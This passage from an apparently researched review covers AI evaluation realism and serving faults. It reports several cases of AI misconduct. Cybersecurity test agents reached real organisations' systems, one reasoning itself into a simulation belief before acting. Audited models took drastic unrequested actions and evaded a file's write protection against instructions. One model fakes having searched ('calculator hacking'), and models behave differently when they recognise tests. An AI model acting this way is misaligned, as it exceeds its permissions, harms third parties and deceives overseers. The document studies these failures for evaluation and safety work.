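Their figures suggest that the choice of simulator matters a great deal. They sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people. In their main table, this gap ranged from 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o to 22 for a model trained to sound human. The gap between different groups of people was 8.1 points, so the best simulator predicted task success almost as well as another group of people, even though it behaved quite differently from them. More capable models were not reliably better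 simulators. Paid participants may also be more patient than real customers, in which case the true gap is larger.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe actions than less realistic ones that test similar risks. This suggests that simple simulations make agents look safer than they are, although differences in the benchmarks' tasks and scoring could explain part of the gap. Simulation can also produce false alarms. The survey cites a false positive rate of 31.2% for a method in which a language model simulates the tools' responses.

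### Safeguards on one side only

A live service may check requests with a classifier and refuse or redirect some of them before they reach the model. An evaluation that bypasses the classifier tests a different system from the one deployed. If the evaluation includes it, evaluators can easily misread the result.

*Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after the model returned to service in July 2026 with a new safety classifier. The classifier had sent nine of the twelve tasks to a different model because they looked related to security, and the benchmark gave each of those a zero, but many people concluded that Claude Fable 5 had become worse. Saxton takes the figures from a news report, and they don't quite add up, because three perfect scores out of twelve would give only 25 if the tasks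 were weighted equally. The explanation is still plausible, because no ordinary decline in the model would affect exactly the tasks that were sent elsewhere.

The low score was an inaccurate measure of the model, but it reflected the service developers would have received. Someone who wanted help fixing a security bug would often have got a different model from the one they had chosen. Evaluators can avoid this confusion by recording which model answered each request and reporting redirected requests separately.

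In cybersecurity tests, evaluators often switch off the classifiers that safeguard the live service, to find out what the model could do if someone got past them. This is a reasonable way to measure a dangerous ability, but it provides no evidence about how well the classifiers work in the live service, which needs a separate test with them switched on.

### Isolated tests that reached the internet

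In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that their sandboxes were less isolated than they had thought. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began investigating after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out, because a misconfiguration had left some test machines connected, although the models had been told they had no access.

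The machines belonged to test environments built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations for AI developers. The models had to break into simulated systems to find a piece of hidden information. In six runs, they gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real internet domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that its staff had checked the name but missed the little-known domain. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular's misconfiguration had also affected its models, and Semafor reported the same of Meta's.

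These failures were rare enough for ordinary checks to miss. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing an affected run. Irregular says that the incidents usually came late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that even normal activity in these tests looks like an attack. The two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

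Checking the network would have been much easier than reading transcripts. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet before the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators also record, for each run, the network rules actually in force, the version of the test software and the safeguards in use. If a fault were discovered months later, they could then work out which results it affected.

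Cutting off internet access is safer, and Semafor reports that Irregular has now done this for all the models it tests. But Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. OpenAI describes a separate test in which UK AISI deliberately connected agents to the internet so that they could download tools. UK AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The instructions had listed which systems the agents could attack, but hadn't explained how they could use the internet.

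The incidents also show how a model's beliefs about its environment can affect its actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 at first reasoned that one of its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and took the action. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents happened in different circumstances and are not a controlled comparison of the models.

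Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. That's a reasonable expectation, but the company doesn't describe testing it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators worry more often about the opposite case, in which a model correctly recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell a test from deployment.

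In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether each conversation was an evaluation. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

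The exact scores depend on the method. Changing the questions shifted a model's score by up to 0.08, and every judging model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but all 12 models scored well above 0.5.

A model can detect tests almost perfectly when they have an obvious format. In a study at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own transcripts came from tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of conversations from the live service. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

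A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is in one otherwise. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They found such mentions in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of live conversations. These rates probably understate awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The true rate should lie between these figures and those obtained by asking the model directly.

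#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is more mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments. In one from 2025, researchers altered models' internal numerical values to make them more or less aware of being tested. This changed their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another 2025 experiment, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. A similar experiment in 2026 found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

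Models that mention a test also tend to behave more safely, but this is weaker evidence than the experiments. A scenario that tempts a model to do something obviously wrong may look artificial and also prompt a refusal, so the model might have refused even if it hadn't suspected a test.

There is also a good argument that some suspicion doesn't make a test less predictive. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model may become suspicious because the task itself has unusually high stakes. If the same task came up in deployment, the model would be suspicious there too, so the test would still predict its behaviour. Mythos 5 fits this argument well, since it mistook the real internet for a simulation. The argument doesn't cover suspicion caused by features of the sandbox, such as a made-up website or an implausible file name, because those clues would be missing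 in deployment.

A developer can check for this by comparing the two settings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures how often the Beam model mentions being tested in its developer's safety tests and on prompts from real use. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the comparison again covers only what the model writes down.

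### Making simulated tests more realistic

Many alignment tests have no real environment. In Petri, a widely used tool, one language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, trying to create situations that bring out bad behaviour.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make these audits more like real use. At each turn, the auditor writes several possible next steps, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The copy then picks the most realistic step. To measure the result, they showed the tested model an audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

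| Tested model | Ordinary audit chosen | Revised audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four improved, but the models could still usually identify the audit. In a separate set of coding audits, the researchers ran the tested model in the software that real coding agents use, with its normal instructions and tool descriptions. This raised how often Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit from 9% to 21%, but the newer models still chose it no more than 3% of the time.

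The more realistic audits also found different problems. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was mostly drastic, unrequested action, such as emailing a regulator, after it found blatant wrongdoing and had no person to turn to. The realistic audits rarely produced such extreme situations, and GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6's score rose. It had refused obviously harmful requests in the ordinary audits, but in the realistic ones it went along with harm that appeared gradually during routine work. The ordinary audits had therefore probably exaggerated GPT-5.5's problem and missed Sonnet 4.6's.

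The revised audits were more realistic but strayed further from the situations the researchers wanted to test. When the auditor instead used a similar amount of computing to make many more attempts, it found more concerning behaviour, though in less realistic conversations. An evaluator looking for the worst a model can do might reasonably prefer the extra attempts.

### Tests built from real usage

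An evaluator can start from a real situation instead of inventing a realistic one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public records of people working with coding agents and cut each one partway through. An auditor model then continued each session for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation in which the agent might exceed its instructions, such as finding a colleague's password after its own had stopped working.

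A judge model compared some of these sessions with other real ones for realism. It preferred the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time, so the added part had little effect on realism. It preferred Petri audits written from scratch only 29% of the time. The comparison used only ten of the original sessions, but the tested models also rarely mentioned a test. They expressed some uncertainty about whether the situation was real in five of 900 audits and never firmly stated that it was a test.

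This method is useful for comparing models in the same situation. For example, Kimi K3 kept getting around a file's write protection after an explicit instruction not to, while GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped. But the method can't show how often the behaviour occurs in normal use, because the auditor deliberately creates the opportunity. The models exceeded their instructions in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the situation.

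#### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took conversations between ChatGPT users and an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Because they chose the conversations at random, the share of bad replies directly estimates the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

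When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types that OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

The results for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the live data, and the predictions were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many did stay about the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the live service had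 35.2, about 21 times as many.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own live service. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any difference in the rate had to come from how they ran the test. Differences of this kind accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test used different software from the live service to generate replies, which they say they have since corrected. So even a test made of real conversations can miss a failure if the system around the model is different.

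Agents are harder to test this way because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had no extra information, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

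Few outside evaluators have recent private data. When the researchers instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for the private data. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but the test covered only chats with OpenAI's models.

Either source can still miss very rare failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then correcting the estimated rate to account for the extra ones. This only works if the old conversations contain the kind of request that triggers the failure, and people may ask a new model to do things they never tried with the previous one.

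## Faults in live services that evaluations missed

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults in the systems around its models. In 2025, the faults were in the servers that run the models. In 2026, they were in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, while the models and servers worked normally.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults.

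The first fault began on 5 August, when the service started sending some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The servers were set up for an upcoming feature that would allow prompts of up to a million tokens, and gave worse answers to ordinary short prompts. At first, 0.8% of requests went to them. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the service spread its load, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

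The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests, because each user sends many requests. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The sticky routing kept some of them there, so they got a run of bad answers while other users noticed nothing. The fault's rate also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. An evaluator who tested the same model through Google would have had almost no chance of seeing the fault.

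The second fault came from a wrong setting that engineers deployed on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

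The third fault was in the code that chooses the next token. It dates from 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5, and complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they removed the code change there too as a precaution.

### How a workaround hid another bug

The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024. Claude models are too large for one chip, so each copy runs on tens of chips or more, with the probabilities for the next token spread across them. Finding the most probable tokens therefore requires comparing results across chips. That December, engineers noticed that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when they should always have chosen it. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

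The cause was a mismatch between number formats. Claude's software computes the probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for FP32. By default, the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) may convert some operations to FP32 for speed. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore run at different precisions.

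A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can lose a token. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.3712 and token B has 0.3708. An operation in FP32 ranks A first. Neighbouring BF16 numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so both probabilities round to 0.3711, and an operation in BF16 may pick B. If one step of the program uses the first result and the next step uses the second, the program can discard A even though it was more probable.

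In August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the December workaround, because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a different bug in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly, though it can make mistakes among the least probable of them. Those mistakes should hardly affect the answer. But for certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token.

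This bug's behaviour depended on the surrounding operations and on whether debugging tools were on. The code also gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so testing it there would not have revealed the bug. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate operation with an exact one, which had become much faster, and moved some other operations to FP32.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

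All three faults got past Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to a small "canary" group. The company blames Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes and its own reliance on noisy evaluations. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's change in load balancing, which seemed routine.

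These reasons are mostly about benchmarks. The postmortem doesn't explain separately why the safety evaluations and the canary releases found nothing. The safety evaluations may have missed the faults because they score whether Claude gives harmful help, and a stray Thai word in a refusal doesn't change that score. A canary group may have been too small, or its trial too short, for a slight rise in complaints to stand out.

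The postmortem also doesn't say which reason applied to which fault, but the details suggest a different explanation for each.

| Fault | Known extent | Most likely reason that tests missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Too rare at first for the sample to show it |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; share unpublished | It occurred, but the final answer was often still right |
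| Lost tokens | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5; share unpublished | The tests did not create the batch sizes and configurations that triggered it |

The last row is the least certain, because Anthropic doesn't publish the batch sizes in its tests. The first row also assumes that the tests went through the live router.

### What a 0.8% fault does to a benchmark score

If a fault affects a share *f* of answers and lowers the accuracy of those answers by *d* points, the average score falls by *f* × *d*. Anthropic hasn't published *d* for the misrouted requests, but if it were 30 points, a severe loss, a fault affecting 0.8% of answers would lower the average by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 points.

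The standard error of a score on *n* questions at accuracy *p* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 points, more than five times the 0.24-point loss. The evaluator would need about 111,000 questions for the loss to equal two standard errors. Comparing the same questions before and after the fault reduces the noise considerably. But if numerical differences change 2% of scores even without the fault, as in some of the tests on small open models, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.45 points, still almost twice the loss.

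At 16%, the loss is 4.8 points, or nearly four standard errors on an ordinary benchmark of 1,000 questions, so the benchmark would probably show it. But the test would have to go through the live router and run at the right time. An evaluator who ran it on 20 August, or who tested a private copy of Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, would have seen a normal score.

Adding more questions to an evaluation wouldn't help detect corrupted output that leaves the final answer correct. A program that searches English responses for unexpected characters could detect the corruption in a single response, and Anthropic has added such a check to its deployment process.

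### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, published by Fortune on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. The API, which gives other companies' software access to Claude, kept working normally.

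The first change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. At the higher setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting made answers slightly worse but much faster, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April. The tests had detected the drop in quality, but Anthropic underestimated how much users would mind it.

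The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it took each step. To make old sessions faster to resume, engineers meant to delete most of that reasoning just once after a session had been idle for over an hour, but the software deleted it on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also prevented the service from reusing stored work, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

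This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated changes made it harder to find. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which stopped the bug from appearing in most sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

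The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to the model to limit its messages between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no drop on the evaluations it used. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set and removed instructions one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

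Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, concluded that the complaints had been well founded and that the models weren't to blame. Unlike in 2025, none of the problems needed other users, a particular chip or a busy server. A single tester running one request at a time could have found the deleted reasoning by leaving a session idle for an hour, or by moving the program's clock forward. However, the tester would have had to use the released version of Claude Code. A test of the same model through the API would have correctly passed, because the API didn't have the fault.

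Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It will also run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

### Release to a small group first

A canary release limits a fault to a small group of users, but it detects the fault only if that group produces a clear signal. Suppose the group receives 10,000 answers a day and normally marks 1% of them as bad, or about 100, with a typical chance variation of about 10 either way. A fault that affects 0.8% of answers adds 80 bad ones. If users report one in ten of these, complaints rise by only eight, which is well within the usual variation. If they report half, complaints rise by 40, and the fault is obvious on the first day.

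Waiting longer makes the less obvious case easier to detect. Over ten days, the eight extra complaints a day become 80, while the random variation grows only to about 32. Engineers therefore use a "soak period", leaving a change with a small group for a set time before releasing it more widely. In 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable.

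If the small group's requests also go to a few lightly loaded servers, the batches will be small, and a bug that depends on larger batches may not appear until the full release. Engineers can avoid this by sending the trial servers as many requests per machine as the others receive. A canary release tests only the change in question. The load-balancing change of 29 August made an existing fault worse, so engineers would have had to release that change gradually too, and monitor the quality of answers as well as speed and error rates.

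### Send the new version a copy of real requests

Engineers can also test a new version on copies of real requests, a method often called shadow traffic. The live service answers users as usual, while engineers score the new version's answers and then discard them. This exposes the new version to realistic prompts, bursts of load and batch sizes before any user depends on it.

The main difficulty is deciding whether the new answers are worse. Small numerical differences can change much of the text even when nothing is wrong, so engineers need a score or a statistical test and can't just look for mismatches. Agents are even harder to test this way, because if both versions carry out the same refund, the customer gets the money twice. The copy therefore needs simulated tools. Copying every request would also roughly double the computing needed, although copying a small share may be enough.

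If engineers copy traffic after the router has chosen a server, they won't detect a fault in the router. Neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions copied traffic, so they contain no evidence of how well it would have worked on these faults.

### Test continuously through the live path

Anthropic intends its continuous evaluations in the live service to catch problems like the misrouted requests. Frequent tests can find faults too small for a single run to detect. A program that sends 1,000 questions an hour collects 168,000 answers in a week. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.1 points, so a loss of 0.24 points would be about two and a half standard errors if the evaluator already had a precise baseline. The routing fault ran for more than three weeks before it grew, so a test on this scale would have had a fair chance of finding it before then.

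Test requests have to take the same path as real ones. In 2026, an experiment that ran only for Anthropic's staff made it harder for them to reproduce what customers saw. A test account with its own settings or reserved servers could have the same problem. Evaluators also need to test each platform separately, because the share of misrouted requests differed by a factor of thousands between Anthropic's service and Google's.

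A check that runs every hour will raise about 438 false alarms a year at the usual 5% significance level, or about 88 at 1%, even if nothing changes. The operator therefore has to set a much stricter threshold or require several bad results in a row, and either choice delays detection.

#### One letter, once an hour

Just detecting that something has changed doesn't require thousands of benchmark questions. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the prompt "x" and asked for one token of output. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the test averages them over a set of requests and compares the averages from two different times.

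To measure the one-letter test's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some changes were tiny, such as a single step of further training. The one-letter test distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an average AUROC of 0.915 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.878 for a test that asked 100 algebra questions. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with the one-letter test and $332 with the algebra questions, at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

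They then monitored 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers for over four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, and they found 37 suspected changes. Two providers replied that they couldn't discuss the details and two others didn't reply, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were real or whether they made the answers worse.

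The method works only where the service returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints did. The method also isn't suited to a fault that affects few requests. The researchers compared groups of 24 requests, and if 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is an 82% chance that none of the 24 does. The method also might not detect a token lost during selection if the service reports the probabilities from before that step.

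### Compare a provider with a reference copy

Outside evaluators can't inspect a provider's servers, but for an open model they can run their own copy of the weights and compare the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question about whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the text matches. If *S* is the average similarity, the distance between the reference and the provider is

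*S*(reference, reference) + *S*(provider, provider) − 2 × *S*(reference, provider)

Suppose two reference answers match at 10 positions on average, and so do two of the provider's answers, but a reference answer and a provider's answer match at only 8. The distance is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. The evaluator then repeatedly compares two sets of reference answers to see how often chance alone gives a distance that large.

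With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised or watermarked versions of several open models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing FP16 from FP32, but this matters little if the evaluator considers that difference harmless. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, accepting either precision. They set a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, so no more than about 0.3 false alarms would be expected. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

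A flag means the answers are different, not that they are worse. On a coding test, the distance between two providers was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass doesn't certify a faithful service, because the test covers only the prompts the evaluator sent. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a study that found checks of this general kind unreliable when a provider uses a quantised model or replaces the model on only some requests.

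#### Faults that affect some of the requests

A provider that sends some of its requests to another model raises the same statistical problem as Anthropic's router. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. Suppose a share *f* of requests goes to the wrong model, and a share *q* of that model's answers is recognisably different. If the right model never gives such answers, the number of requests needed to see at least one, with a probability of 1 − δ, is

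ln(1/δ) / (*f* × *q*)

If 0.8% of requests get a wrong answer and only a quarter of those answers are recognisably wrong, it takes about 1,500 requests to have a 95% chance of spotting at least one. That is four times as many as if all the wrong answers were recognisable.

In practice, the right model sometimes gives unusual answers too. For pairs of clearly different commercial models, Zhang and colleagues needed roughly 64 requests when 5% went to the other model, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%, so the number doubled each time the share halved. For very similar models, it quadruples. At 0.8%, the first pattern would give about 400 requests, and the second would give 2,500 even if it also started from 64 at 5%. Anthropic's misrouted requests went to servers running Sonnet 4 in a different configuration, so the second pattern is probably the better guide, and the true number could be far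 higher.

The researchers also tested a fixed audit of 80 requests on mixtures they made from real answers. When 30% of the answers came from another model, the audit detected this 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because they were closely related.

#### Checking each token

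An evaluator who knows the random seed can check much more closely. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a reference copy of the model should choose nearly all the same tokens as the provider. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to tell real faults from numerical noise. They feed the provider's whole answer to the reference copy, which processes all the tokens in parallel. At each position, they compare the score of the token the provider chose with the score of the token the reference would have chosen. The gap is zero if the tokens match, and small if rounding tipped the choice between two nearly tied tokens. A fault that loses a token, as Anthropic's did, should usually leave a large gap.

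More than 98% of tokens matched when both sides followed the same specification, so the evaluator has to collect evidence over many tokens. The table gives the AUROC for several deliberate faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model for the method.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
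| KV cache stored in 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The researchers also simulated a selection bug in which, for 1% of tokens, the engine ignored the model's scores and picked one of the top two candidates at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not distinguish this bug from ordinary noise. But when they kept only the very largest gaps, 10,000 tokens were enough to detect it reliably with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator looking for rare faults should therefore check for extreme values as well as a shift in the average.

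This method seems the best suited to faults like Anthropic's second and third, and a developer could use it on its own closed models. But the reference copy must not share the fault. Anthropic's approximate top-k code worked correctly on an ordinary processor, so a reference on different hardware would have been more useful than another TPU server. Using different hardware increases the numerical noise the check has to allow for. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, which some services use to save time.

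Outsiders can use the method with greedy decoding, which needs no seed. The researchers compared five public services running Llama 3.1 8B with their own BF16 copy, using about 500,000 tokens from each. One service was close to the BF16 reference, and another matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. The other three differed more from the reference, but two of those used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass the check by serving the proper model only when a user asks for greedy decoding.

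#### Tools from the model's developer

Some developers of open models publish tests for the companies that serve them. Karvonen and colleagues cite results from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. In those results, some providers of Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the official service in how they called tools. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader test that the company released with its K2.6 model. The company publishes the test settings and the official service's scores on several benchmarks, such as an average of 98.4% over 32 attempts at a mathematics competition. A provider that scores much lower under the same settings probably has a fault.

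These tests are easy to interpret because they measure tasks that users care about. They are less sensitive than token-by-token checks and cover only one family of models. Moonshot also sells access to its own Kimi service, which it advertises as performing better on tool calls, so independent evaluators should repeat the comparison.

### Privacy and user reports

Anthropic limits engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. These limits affect checks on copied or recorded traffic, but not benchmarks or comparisons with a reference copy, because the evaluator writes the prompts for those. As a compromise, a program could replay private conversations and report only the size of any discrepancies, although engineers would still need some example to find the cause.

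User reports fill part of this gap, and in 2026 the company gave particular credit to users who posted specific, reproducible examples. But reports are hard to interpret when several faults overlap, and a complaint that Claude "feels worse" doesn't show which server, version or setting is involved.

### The objection that users meet the fault first

Relying on tests in the live service can expose users to a fault for weeks. Anthropic's routing fault lasted 30 days before the company deployed a fix, and the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning lasted 15 days.

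A better evaluation might well have caught the word limits or the lost tokens before release, but not the effect of the later load-balancing change. Once such a change is live, it is important to find the damage quickly, and an hourly test through the live router could have shown a 4.8-point loss within hours. Gradual release reduces the harm further. A fault that reaches 1% of users for one day causes about 3,000 times less exposure than one that reaches all users for 30 days.

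The objection is much stronger for dangerous failures. A single answer that helps someone build a weapon may do harm that no later fix can undo. User reports won't reveal such failures, because a person who wanted that answer has no reason to complain. Anthropic did not state in either of its accounts whether the faults changed how often Claude refused harmful requests.

Operators can look for such changes by regularly sending harmful test prompts through the live service, with only the tester seeing the answers. Rare faults can be easier to see in refusals than in accuracy, because when a model almost always refuses, the number of prompts it complies with varies little by chance. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 such prompts a day and the model normally complies with one on average. If a fault sends 0.8% of them to servers where the model complies half the time, it will comply with about four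 more. Without the fault, it would comply with five or more on fewer than one day in 250, so the tester could notice the fault within a day or two, even though it would barely change a benchmark score.
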